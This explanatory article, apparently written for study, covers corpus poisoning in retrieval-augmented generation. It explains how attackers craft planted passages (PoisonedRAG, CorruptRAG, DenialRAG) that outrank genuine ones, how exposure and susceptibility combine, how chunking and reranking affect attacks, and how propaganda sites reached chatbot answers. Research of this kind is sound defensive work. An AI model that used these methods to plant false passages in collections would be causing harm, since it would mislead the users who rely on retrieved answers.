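# How language models handle mixed benign and adversarial passages in retrieval-augmented generation

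## What is a mixed set of retrieved passages, and how is its effect measured?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using passages that a search component retrieves from a document collection. Without those passages, the model has only its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Developers use RAG because updating a collection is far cheaper than retraining a model, and because a collection can hold information that wasn't in the training data, such as this morning's news or a company's internal handbook. But anyone who can write to the collection gains some influence over the answers and can plant false passages, which researchers call corpus poisoning. A planted passage often reaches the model together with harmless ones. This combination is a mixed set, and the model has to write one answer from passages that may contradict each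 other.

### From the collection to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, often about a paragraph long. A neural network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get vectors that lie close together. A database stores the vectors. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this indexing as an offline phase, separate from use.

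When a question arrives, the retriever takes over. It encodes the question, compares the result with the stored vectors and returns the best-scoring passages. The number it returns is the retrieval depth, written k. Another survey, by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, puts the step into a formula:

$$R(q, D) = \mathrm{Top}_k\{\sigma(E(q), E(D_i))\}$$

Here q is the question, D is the collection, D_i is one text in it, E is the encoder, and σ measures the similarity between two vectors. The formula scores a passage only by its similarity to the question, so a false passage can score as high as a true one.

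Next comes packing. The system puts the k passages in some order, labels them, joins them to the question and an instruction, and drops whatever exceeds the model's input limit. Palanisamy and colleagues count this among the underexplored weak points of RAG, since a tight limit can displace useful evidence. The generator, which is the language model at the end of the line, then writes the answer y:

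$$y = F(q, R(q, D), P)$$

F stands for the generator and P for the instruction. The notation represents the retrieved passages as a set, which leaves out the order they always have in a real prompt.

### Five passages about Chicago Fire

The example throughout is the question "How many episodes are in Chicago Fire season 4?", which comes from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The correct answer is 23, and the attacker wants the system to answer 24. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses this question to compare a planted passage with the highest-scoring passage from the original collection. Contriever, a widely used retriever, gave the planted passage a similarity score of 1.406. The genuine passage, a note about which audience ratings someone had used, scored 1.216.

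Suppose that k is 5 and the generator receives these passages:

1. a short text stating that season 4 has 24 episodes, which the attacker wrote;
2. an episode guide that gives the total as 23;
3. the note about audience ratings;
4. a paragraph on the Great Chicago Fire of 1871;
5. a paragraph on the migration of eels.

The text with the figure 24 is the poisoned passage, which an attacker planted to make the generator give a particular wrong answer. The other four passages are clean, which means only that the attacker did not write them. A clean passage can still be useless or contain an honest mistake. The episode guide is a supporting passage because it contains the correct answer. The ratings note is a distractor because it is on the topic of the question but doesn't help answer it. The paragraphs on the 1871 fire and on eels are unrelated passages. A retriever might return the fire paragraph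 by mistake because of the shared words, but the eel paragraph would more likely come from an experimenter who wanted pure noise. The poisoned share is the number of poisoned passages divided by k, which here is 1/5, or 20%.

Experimenters sometimes add a guiding passage, which they create to lead to the correct answer and to match the question as closely as the poisoned passage does. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) contains one for the same question, a single sentence written by a language model that includes the total of 23. The difference between guiding and supporting passages matters when reading results, because a supporting passage must reach the top k with its author's original wording, whereas a guiding passage is worded for the question.

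Su and colleagues instead sort passages into adversarial, untouched and guiding ones. Their untouched passage is whichever one the retriever ranks highest in the original collection, so it may be a supporting passage for one question and a distractor for another. In the Chicago Fire example, it is the ratings note. An average over untouched passages therefore combines questions where the generator received evidence against the poison with questions where it received none.

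That blending matters because a mixed set is interesting mainly for the conflict between its passages. If an attacker plants five texts that all give 24, and they take all five places, the generator has no conflicting passages to weigh. It can either repeat 24 or reject every passage and rely on parametric knowledge. A high rate of wrong answers in this case is little evidence of how the generator handles disagreement. Nearly the same is true of a set that contains both poisoned and benign passages but none that supports the correct answer. If the poisoned text appears with the ratings note and three paragraphs on eels, it is the only passage that gives an episode count, so a generator that repeats this count has ignored no retrieved evidence.

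### What the attacker can do

Most work on the subject assumes that the attacker can add text to the collection but cannot control the retriever or the generator. In a strict version of this setup, from *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026), the attacker knows the target question, the correct answer and the wrong answer to promote, and may insert exactly one document of at most 100 words. The attacker cannot see the rest of the collection, how the retriever ranks documents, the system's instructions or any defence in use. Zhurekbay and colleagues argue that this is realistic because a person may be able to edit one public paragraph, publish one web page that a search engine indexes, or change one entry in a company's knowledge base.

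Other studies assume a more capable attacker. Some allow several planted passages per question, as in the five-passage version of the PoisonedRAG attack. Tran and colleagues also describe attackers who can inspect the retriever's parameters and tune their text against them, and attackers who tamper with the training of the retriever or the generator. They treat prompt injection, in which the planted text contains an instruction to the model, as a separate mechanism. A poisoned passage here contains a claim, and it works only if the generator accepts it as evidence.

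### The measures

Accuracy is the share of test questions that the system answers correctly. Abstention is the share on which it declines to answer, for instance because the passages conflict. The attack success rate is the share on which it gives the attacker's answer. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, a generator that abstains whenever the passages contain both 23 and 24 has poor accuracy and an attack success rate near zero, which may be suitable for a hospital but useless for a quiz.

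Attack success also runs together two quite different events. The retriever has to return the poisoned passage, and the generator has to adopt its answer. Exposure is the probability that at least one poisoned passage is among the k retrieved. Susceptibility is the probability that the generator gives the attacker's answer once that has happened. Writing E for exposure, S for susceptibility and b for the rate at which the system gives the attacker's answer with no poisoned passage present,

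$$\text{attack success rate} = E \cdot S + (1 - E) \cdot b.$$

If b is zero, a system with exposure of 90% and susceptibility of 50% has an attack success rate of 45%, and so does a system with exposure of 50% and susceptibility of 90%. A better retriever would help the first system a lot. The second system's generator adopts almost any poisoned passage it receives, so an attacker who learns to rank passages higher could nearly double the attack success rate. Experiments that bypass the retriever and place passages directly in the prompt fix exposure at 100%, so they measure only susceptibility.

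The term b is the reason for a common filter. Zhurekbay and colleagues keep only the questions that the system answers correctly when no poisoned passage is present. If, even without the poison, a model answered that season 4 had 24 episodes, counting that answer as a successful attack would attribute an existing error to the poison. The filter removes such cases, but it leaves only questions that the model could answer from parametric knowledge or the clean passages, and a model may well resist poison more on those than on questions it cannot otherwise answer. If each model has its own filter, a weak model also keeps fewer and probably easier questions than a strong one, so their attack success rates are measured on different questions.

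Su and colleagues rely mainly on the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. In question answering, it usually measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "23" and the system writes "There are 23 episodes in season 4", one of its seven words matches. Precision is 1/7, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.25, even though the answer is correct. An answer of "24" scores zero, and so does a refusal. A fall in F1 therefore shows that the answers got worse, but not whether they moved towards the attacker's answer.

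### When a correct answer counts as a successful attack

Someone still has to decide what "gives the attacker's answer" means, and the cheapest rule is a string match. Zhurekbay and colleagues use one: the attack succeeds if the attacker's answer occurs anywhere in the response. For a bare "24" this works. It goes wrong when the generator mentions 24 in order to reject it. (It can go wrong in sillier ways too, since the string 24 also occurs inside 2024.)

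*Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a rejection of this kind. Given a false passage that put the same season at 127 episodes, GPT-4 mentioned the figure, called it "likely an error", and answered 23. Several smaller Llama-2 and Vicuna models, which the researchers had fine-tuned, answered 127. A string match on 127 would have scored all of these responses as successes for the attacker, including GPT-4's.

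Alternatively, a second language model, the judge, can read the response and count the attack as successful only if the response gives the attacker's answer and omits the correct one. This fixes the GPT-4 case but can miss successful attacks. The poisoned passages in *DenialRAG* name the correct answer and deny it, so for Chicago Fire they contain both 23 and 24. A generator that accepts such a passage may repeat the denial along with the false answer, and the judge would then not count the attack as a success because the response mentions the correct answer.

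| Response | String match on 24 | Judge: 24 given, 23 absent | Has the system adopted 24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "24" | success | success | yes |
| "One source gives 24, but the total is 23" | success | failure | no |
| "24, not 23 as often reported" | success | failure | yes |
| "The sources conflict, so I can't tell" | failure | failure | no |

String matching overstates the attack's success, and the literal absence rule can understate it. Ideally, the judge would determine which answer the response endorses, but that introduces the judge's own errors. The choice of measure probably matters most for capable models, which tend to explain their answers, and for defences that have the generator discuss conflicts between passages. Both produce more responses such as "one source gives 24, but", so string matching would make them look worse than they are.

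### A case outside the laboratory

Experimenters know which passages are poisoned because they planted them, but poisoned passages on the open web are hard to identify. In presenting its *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI notes that attackers already use some of the published attacks on RAG components. The best-known specific claim comes from *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report by Miller, Perry and Devine that the British think tank Demos published in July 2026. GEO stands for generative engine optimisation, the practice of getting content into the answers of AI systems.

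Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner Group, set up the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights organisation, and both the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it. According to Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*, an Arabic article based on conversations with the researchers, they turned 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles into 600 questions of the kind ordinary users might ask. They put these to five models in English, French and German and collected 3,000 responses. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in the Euronews article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of the responses treated the foundation's material as a legitimate part of the debate, repeated it uncritically or endorsed it. Another 30.9% addressed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions,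 and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that the study had used a since-retired model that was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT.

The 16.6% is a looser measure than an attack success rate, because a response can count toward it without endorsing the false claim. It also doesn't separate exposure from susceptibility. The questions came from the foundation's own stories, which makes its pages unusually likely to be retrieved. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile but specific blog post, cites an earlier audit of a different pro-Russian network in which 8% of answers cited the network's sites, almost always when the question matched a story that appeared nowhere else. If the foundation's claims were similarly isolated, many of the Demos responses came from sets with little or no conflicting evidence. flyingpenguin also objects that the test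 cannot distinguish retrieval from memory, because the stories may have been in the models' training data. The links in the responses suggest retrieval, but they don't establish that the linked page changed the answer.

The report defines RAG poisoning as deliberate manipulation. The foundation's articles are certainly propaganda, but the claim that someone built them for AI systems to retrieve is an inference from how the websites look. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, summarises the evidence: 98% of the audited pages allowed AI crawlers unlimited text extraction, and the articles had dense statistics, few hedges and invented chains of attribution. flyingpenguin replies that a standard WordPress plugin produces this crawler setting automatically, and that Demos's own release page and the Euronews article have the same setting. If so, the setting is almost no evidence of intent. The style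 of the articles is weak evidence too, since propaganda for human readers has the same features. Demos has documented AI systems citing a sanctioned source with approval, and it suspects, but has not shown, that the pages were planted deliberately. Evidence of intent would have to come from the operators themselves. The leaked papers on Russia's "Project 2026", a different operation, are an example of such evidence, and The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* cites them as a sign that influence campaigns are turning to the sources AI systems draw on.

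## How do poisoned and harmless passages come to be retrieved together?

A retriever returns a fixed number of passages, k, that best match the question. It picks up a poisoned passage because someone wrote that passage to match. Clean passages make up the rest, whether or not they help, because the retriever returns k passages even when the collection barely covers the question. The number of poisoned passages retrieved, and the kind of clean text retrieved with them, depend on the scoring method, the collection and the processing around retrieval.

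### Two ways to score a passage

Dense retrievers such as Contriever usually compare the vectors of question and passage by their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i q_i d_i$$

This similarity score has no maximum, so the planted Chicago Fire passage's score of 1.406 means only that it ranks above the ratings note, which scored 1.216. Some systems instead use cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1 because it divides by the lengths of the vectors.

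BM25, an older method, works on words:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(\alpha+1)}{f(t,d)+\alpha\left(1-\beta+\beta\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here t stands for each word of the question in turn, f(t,d) is how often t occurs in the passage, |d| is the passage's length, L is the average passage length, and α and β are constants that the developer sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is a weight that is larger for words found in fewer passages, so "Chicago" counts for much more than "many". The fraction rises as a word is repeated but levels off, and a long passage needs more repetitions than a short one to reach the same score.

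The two methods can score the same passage very differently. The ratings note shares no word with the question, so BM25 would give its text a score of zero, yet Contriever ranked it above every other genuine passage in a collection of about 2.7 million. Both methods favour short texts that focus on the exact subject of the question, and an attacker who knows the question can easily write one.

### Why the planted passage ranks first

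Articles about a television series usually aren't written to answer one particular question. They cover renewals, casting and ratings, and if they give an episode total at all, it may be in the middle of a paragraph about something else. The planted passage covers only the subject of the question.

Su and colleagues planted five false passages for the Chicago Fire question and printed the ten passages that Contriever then returned:

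| Rank | Score | Content | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | season 4 has 24 episodes | poisoned |
| 2 | 1.278 | season 4 has 24 episodes | poisoned |
| 3 | 1.216 | note on audience ratings | clean |
| 4 | 1.197 | renewal for season 2 | clean |
| 5 | 1.195 | crossovers with a sister series | clean |
| 6 | 1.193 | renewal for season 6 | clean |
| 7 | 1.190 | season 4 has 24 episodes | poisoned |
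| 8 | 1.183 | season 4 has 24 episodes | poisoned |
| 9 | 1.183 | season 1 grew to 24 episodes | clean |
| 10 | 1.176 | renewal for season 5 | clean |

Below the top two passages, the scores are so close that a small change of wording could reorder them. The share of poisoned passages therefore depends on how many are retrieved. It is 100% for the top 2, 40% for the top 5, 50% for the top 8 and 40% for the top 10, so retrieving more passages does not steadily reduce it.

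Six of the ten passages are clean, but none of them gives the total for season 4, and nothing in the set contradicts the attacker's answer of 24. The passage at rank 9 may even do harm, because it gives 24 for a different season, and a careless reader would take that as confirmation.

### What fills the remaining places

If all N poisoned passages rank at the top, clean passages get the remaining k − N places, or none when N is at least k. With N = k = 5, the generator may receive only poisoned passages, but it may also receive some clean ones, since poisoned passages don't always rank that high. In the Chicago Fire list, only two of the five poisoned passages reached the top five.

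Poisoned passages push clean ones off the bottom of the retrieved list. Suppose the retriever returns the top five passages (k = 5), and the only one supporting the true answer ranks fifth. If an attacker plants a passage that ranks first, the supporting passage drops to sixth, and the generator receives the false answer without the true one.

Often the retrieved set has no supporting passage to remove. In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) ran Contriever on the 3,452 test questions of Natural Questions with no poison in the collection. A passage that the dataset marks as containing the answer appeared in the top ten for only about 1,070 questions, or 31%. The true share must be somewhat higher, because some unmarked passages also contain the answer, but distractors probably still take all ten places for a large share of questions. Korn drew his test set from the questions that passed this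 check, so his results describe cases where the collection contained good evidence.

A small collection makes this worse. If a company handbook has two paragraphs on parental leave and k is 10, the retriever fills the other eight places with paragraphs on sick leave and perhaps expense claims, unless the developer has set a minimum score. A false paragraph on parental leave would have little competition for a high rank, and at most two passages could contradict it.

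### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the attack that most later studies use or modify. It appeared as a preprint in February 2024 and was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. A planted text must score high enough for the retriever to return it, and it must lead the generator to the wrong answer when the generator reads it alone. To meet these conditions, each text has one part that matches the question and another that presents the false answer as ordinary fact.

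The second condition involves no clean passages. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a text that misleads a model on its own is also more likely to mislead it when retrieved alongside other passages. That is plausible, but it leaves open how much the other passages matter.

Their comparisons show that neither condition is enough on its own. On Natural Questions, a text consisting only of the question always reached the top five, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. Text optimised only against a language model never reached the top five and succeeded on 2% of questions. False prose without the matching part took 48% of the retrieved places and succeeded on 69% of questions, while the full attack took 96% of the places and succeeded on 97%. The passages in the Chicago Fire list resemble the version without the matching part, which probably explains why so many ranked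 low.

The main experiments used 100 questions from each of three datasets, with five planted texts per question and Contriever retrieving the top five passages. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator, the attack success rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and 91% on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions. Across eight generators, the rate on Natural Questions ranged from 88% to 97%. It was still 95% when the collection held 21 million Wikipedia passages instead of 2.7 million, presumably because most of the extra passages were about other subjects and didn't compete with the planted texts.

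These figures are of little use for understanding mixed sets, as Korn also objects. If planted texts took 96% of five places, the generator received on average 0.2 clean passages per question. The scoring also favors the attack. Without any poison, the system answered only 70% of the Natural Questions items correctly, and Zou and colleagues did not exclude the questions it got wrong. They also scored by string match, and when they checked GPT-4's responses by hand, the attack's measured success rate fell from 97% to 92%.

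Their results from varying k, the number of passages retrieved, are more informative. The attack success rate stayed high up to k = 5 and fell beyond that, when clean passages began to fill the k − 5 extra places. Nearly all five planted texts were still retrieved at these depths, so exposure had not fallen. Susceptibility must have fallen instead, with the generator following the poison less often when it also had clean text to read. Consistent with this, when k was fixed at 5, the success rate rose with the number of planted texts, N, until N reached 5, and then levelled off.

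Users may also phrase the question differently from the attacker. When GPT-4 reworded the questions before retrieval, the planted texts' share of the retrieved passages fell from 96% to 83% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 70% on MS-MARCO, but stayed at 100% on HotpotQA. Attack success rates fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. The planted texts still largely match the reworded questions because they share the subject as well as the original wording.

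Later attacks need fewer poisoned texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, which uses only one per question. When the retriever returns that text among k > 1 passages, the other k − 1 are clean.

### The choice of retriever

Su and colleagues measured exposure for five dense retrievers with five poisoned passages per question. Contriever-MS is a version of Contriever with further training on MS-MARCO, and DPR and ANCE are other neural retrievers. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions items for which at least one poisoned passage was in the top k:

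| k | Contriever | Contriever-MS | DPR-Single | DPR-Multi | ANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 88 | 54 | 47 | 66 |
| 5 | 85 | 97 | 77 | 78 | 85 |
| 10 | 94 | 99 | 83 | 86 | 89 |
| 20 | 96 | 100 | 90 | 94 | 93 |

The choice of retriever matters a lot at a retrieval depth of 1 and much less at 20. On HotpotQA, exposure for every retriever was already at least 83% at a depth of 1 and at least 97% at a depth of 10. The percentages appear to come from 100 questions per dataset, so differences of a few points mean little.

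In the same experiment with guiding passages, which lead to the correct answer, DPR-Single ranked a guiding passage first for 75% of the Natural Questions items. It ranked a poisoned passage first for only 54%, although the same procedure had generated both kinds. A retriever that measured only topical similarity should hardly distinguish them. Su and colleagues suggest that guiding passages may be closer to the retriever's training data. If so, DPR-Single favours facts that resemble that data, and there is no reason to expect the same preference with a company's internal documents. On HotpotQA the gap was 9 points instead of 21, though guiding passages already ranked first for 92% of the items, which left less room for a gap.

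The retriever also affected the final answers. With ten retrieved passages and an ordinary prompt, GPT-4 had an F1 score of 44.9 with Contriever and 60.0 with DPR-Single. The model chose from fixed options, so F1 here combines the share of correct answers among the questions it answered with the share among all questions, and does not measure word overlap. F1 differed by 15 points and exposure by 11, so DPR-Single may also have helped in other ways, such as by returning fewer poisoned passages per question or better clean ones.

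### 432 configurations

Most studies change one setting at a time. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested every combination of seven:

- two datasets, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO;
- three retrievers, namely BM25, a dense retriever called BGE, and a graph-based one that follows links between related documents;
- retrieval depths of 2, 3 and 5;
- three database arrangements, with one poisoned database, two databases of which one is poisoned, or two poisoned databases;
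- chunks, the pieces into which the software splits documents, of 512 or 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word);
- overlaps of 64 or 100 tokens between neighbouring chunks;
- two generators, Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b.

That gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 432 configurations. Pereira and colleagues then fitted a linear regression, which estimates how much each setting changes an outcome when the others are averaged out. The baseline is BM25 on HotpotQA with k = 2, one database and Llama 4 Scout. They published the five largest effects for each outcome, shown here in percentage points, and a dash marks an effect outside the top five:

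| Change from the baseline | Exposure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graph retriever | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Dense retriever | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| MS-MARCO | −10.3 | – |
| k = 3 | +4.2 | – |
| k = 5 | +9.2 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | +16.9 |
| Second database | – | −4.4 |
| Poison in both databases | – | +6.2 |

Going from two passages to five raised exposure by 9.2 points. It changed attack success by at most 4.4 points in either direction on average, since that effect isn't among the five largest. Some of the extra exposure evidently did not lead to wrong answers. The dense retriever, by contrast, had a larger effect on attack success than on exposure. It also raised the rate of correct answers by 9.8 points, which suggests that it supplied better clean passages as well as fewer poisoned ones.

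The choice of generator had the largest effect on attack success. Gpt-oss-120b declined to answer 8.0 points less often than Llama 4 Scout and answered correctly 8.8 points less often. Declining more often seems to have partly protected Llama 4 Scout.

The second database was a copy of the first, so it added no new evidence. A clean copy gave each clean passage a second chance of being retrieved and pushed the poisoned passages down the ranking, which lowered attack success by 4.4 points. Poisoning the copy too raised attack success by 6.2 points, leaving it 1.8 points higher than with the single poisoned database. A second database of independent sources might lower attack success more than a copy, but this experiment didn't test one.

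Results also varied across the 432 configurations in ways that the averages don't show. The strongest interaction for attack success was between dataset and retriever, followed by the one between dataset, retriever and depth. The graph retriever reduced exposure most on MS-MARCO, while on HotpotQA exposure was high with every retriever and close to its ceiling at the larger depths. A developer who switches to a graph retriever therefore can't assume a 17-point reduction.

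The study has other limits. It used 100 pairs of similar questions, chosen to make the datasets comparable, and retrieved at most five passages per question, while many systems retrieve ten or more. The paper gives no standard errors for its coefficients, so the smaller ones may be noise. The poisoned paragraphs also repeated the question's key terms, which raises their BM25 scores. BM25's poor results may therefore be due as much to the attack as to the retriever, and Pereira and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kind of passage they tested.

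### Chunking and reranking

In the factorial study, chunk size and overlap made no consistent difference to any outcome. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) report nearly the opposite in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*. They tested PoisonedRAG and two later attacks, first with a plain retriever and then in a pipeline that also split documents into chunks and reranked the results. A reranker is a second model that reads the question and a passage together and rescores the passage. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so it only sorts the passages the retriever has found, and the generator receives the best of them.

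With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the attack success rate fell from 88.2% to 13.3% for PoisonedRAG, from 90.2% to 15.1% for RAG Paradox, and from 94.3% to 32.2% for Joint-GCG. The drops were similarly steep for the other five generators and on the other two datasets.

Nie and colleagues attribute part of this to fragmentation. If a chunk boundary separates the text that matches the question from the text that gives the false answer, no single chunk does both. They divided the similarity score of a document's best chunk by the score of the whole document. For PoisonedRAG, the median ratio was 0.32 with 128-character chunks and roughly 0.7 with 512-character chunks. Rerankers reliably kept a chunk only when its ratio was about 0.70 or higher.

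The conflict with the null result is smaller than it looks, because the two studies measured chunks in different units. A token of English text is about four characters, so a chunk of 512 characters is about a quarter as long as one of 512 tokens. The largest chunks in the study that used characters were much smaller than the smallest in the study that used tokens. A planted paragraph probably fits whole into 512 tokens, so increasing the limit to 768 would change nothing. Chunk size seems to matter when chunks are short enough to split the planted text.

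The size of the drop is harder to accept. PoisonedRAG's false statements were originally about 30 words long, and even with the matching part such a text would normally fit into 512 characters. Its ratio should then be 1, so Nie and colleagues must have used longer documents than the original attack did. It is also odd that a reranker, which ranks passages higher when they answer the question directly, would rank a text written to do that so low. The main comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so it can't show which of them caused the drop. A test with the original short texts would help.

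Chunking and reranking protect against attacks that ignore these steps. Nie and colleagues also wrote passages with both steps in mind, and these succeeded on about 90% of questions in the full pipeline, so a reranker may not stop newer attacks. Results from a plain retriever may still greatly overstate how well older attacks would work in a modern system.

### Exposure times susceptibility

If a system almost never gives the attacker's answer without poison, the term b drops out of the earlier formula for attack success, which leaves exposure times susceptibility:

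$$\text{attack success rate}\approx E\cdot S$$

Korn published the figures needed to check this. In one condition, he planted a single false passage of 80 to 120 words per question, written in the style of the collection and without any attempt to raise its rank. A standard system retrieved ten passages with Contriever, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answer. The planted passage was retrieved for about 61.5% of questions, and GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer in 52.1% of those cases. Multiplying the two rates gives 32.0%, close to the measured attack success rate of 32.8%. The 0.8-point difference would be accounted for if the system happened to give the attacker's answer to about 2% of the 38.5% of questions where the planted passage was not retrieved.

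For a passage optimised as in CorruptRAG, exposure was close to 100% and attack success was 83.0%. Korn attributes 32.2 of the 50.2 additional points to more persuasive text and the remaining 18.0 to better retrieval. But attack success is the product of exposure and susceptibility, and both rose, so the split depends on which is changed first. If susceptibility rises to 83.0% while exposure stays at 61.5%, attack success is 51%, a gain of only 19 points, and better retrieval accounts for the other 32. Korn's figures therefore don't establish that more persuasive text mattered more than better retrieval for this standard system.

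Because attack success is the product of exposure and susceptibility, retrieving more passages reduces it only if susceptibility falls enough to more than offset any rise in exposure. Su and colleagues found that going from five to ten passages raised Contriever's exposure on Natural Questions from 85% to 94%. For attack success to fall, susceptibility would have to drop by more than about a tenth of its value, for example from 50% to below about 45%. Whether it does depends on how the generator uses the additional clean passages.

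## Do models ignore passages that are merely irrelevant?

Adding unrelated passages to the input changes the answers of many recent generators fairly little, provided that the input also includes a supporting passage. Distractors do more damage because they can seem to contain an answer when they don't. Both effects occur without an attacker, so some of the wrong answers from a mixed set would have occurred even without the poisoned passages.

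### Early signs of harm

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy fell dramatically. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information helped. Arithmetic problems are a harsh test, though, because people solving them usually assume every detail matters.

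Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, studied the same weakness in retrieval by testing Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on five question-answering datasets. Accuracy fell sharply on all five when the model received passages that had ranked first for other questions. Even the top Google result for the question itself lowered accuracy on two datasets, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. In one case, the model could name the actor who played Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*, but answered incorrectly after receiving a passage about an actor called Jason who had played someone else.

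A random passage gave the model no evidence to use, so it could answer correctly only by ignoring the passage and relying on parametric knowledge. The task is different with mixed sets because they often contain a supporting passage that the model can use.

### The Power of Noise

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, tested this easier case. For 10,000 questions from Natural Questions, they placed the supporting passage next to the question and added either distractors or unrelated passages. The distractors were the passages that Contriever ranked highest among those without the answer, and the unrelated passages were random picks from Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 2 7B in percent:

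| Passages added | Distractors | Unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4 | 56.4 |
| 1 | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| 4 | 38.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 37.2 | 55.8 |
| 14 | 41.2 | 58.6 |
| 18 | 37.8 | 55.9 |

A single distractor lowered accuracy by almost 14 points. A single unrelated passage lowered it by nearly 8, but accuracy recovered as more were added, and with 12 to 16 of them it was slightly higher than with the supporting passage alone. Another model, MPT, improved from 21.5% to 29.3% with four unrelated passages, while Falcon got worse. The order of the passages also mattered. Llama 2 scored only 34.7% when 18 unrelated passages stood between the supporting passage and the question.

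The paper is best known for the claim that random passages raise accuracy by up to 35%. That figure is a relative gain from a different experiment, in which Llama 2 received four retrieved passages that might or might not include the answer. Adding 15 random passages raised accuracy by 6.6 points, from 18.7% to 25.3%. Reddit passages and strings of random words worked as well, which suggests that the content of the added text had little to do with the gain. Cuconasu and colleagues speculated that extra text keeps the model's attention from concentrating on too few tokens, but they did not fully explain the effect.

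### What happened when the answers could be longer

There is a simpler explanation. The original experiment asked for answers of at most five tokens, told the model to write NO-RES if no passage contained the answer, and cut off every response after 15 tokens. It also supplied the prompt as raw text, without the formatting that chat models expect. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, first reproduced the gain under these conditions. They then added the chat formatting, dropped the five-token and NO-RES instructions, and raised the limit to 100 tokens. The table compares accuracy, in percent, with the supporting passage alone and with 14 unrelated passages added:

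| Generator | Original, alone | Original, 14 added | Revised, alone | Revised, 14 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

In the revised setup, adding 14 unrelated passages lowered every model's accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The earlier gains came largely from an artificially low starting point. In the most extreme case, 73.6% of Llama 3's outputs were placeholder text, such as a blank to be filled in, when it had only the supporting passage. Adding passages happened to make this rarer. Mazuryk and colleagues also checked whether the 4-bit compression of the original models caused the gain, but it persisted without compression.

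A second revised prompt, which let the model say it was unsure, gave less uniform results. Qwen2.5 gained 2.2 points from the 14 unrelated passages, while the other four models lost between 0.5 and 5.0. The replication also tested the revised prompts only with a supporting passage next to the question. The 35% figure came from retrieved sets that often lacked one, so the replication doesn't directly overturn it, although those tests used the same restrictive instructions and 15-token limit. Padding a prompt with random text because of the 2024 result would still be a mistake. For models of this size, unrelated passages seem to do little harm when good evidence is present and the model isn't tightly restricted in how it answers.

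### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Some distractors help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B. To complete the sentence "In Argentina, people speak the language of", the model favoured words such as "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the primary language of Russia came first, it favoured "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't contain the answer, but it shows that the answer should be a language. A question that begins "How many episodes" already shows what kind of answer fits, so this benefit is probably smaller in question answering.

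Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, therefore replaced the yes-or-no label with a scale. They give the generator a question and one passage that lacks the answer, and tell it to answer from the passage or else output NO-RESPONSE. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the generator does not abstain:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

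Suppose a generator abstains with probability 0.95 when it receives the Chicago Fire question and the ratings note. The note's distracting effect is then 0.05. If the generator abstains with probability 0.3 when it receives the passage that gives 24 episodes for season 1, that passage's effect is 0.7. The measure also counts a generator as distracted if it ignores the instruction and answers 23 from parametric knowledge. Amiraz and colleagues accept this weakness because they use the score mainly to compare passages for the same question, where the error should affect all of them similarly.

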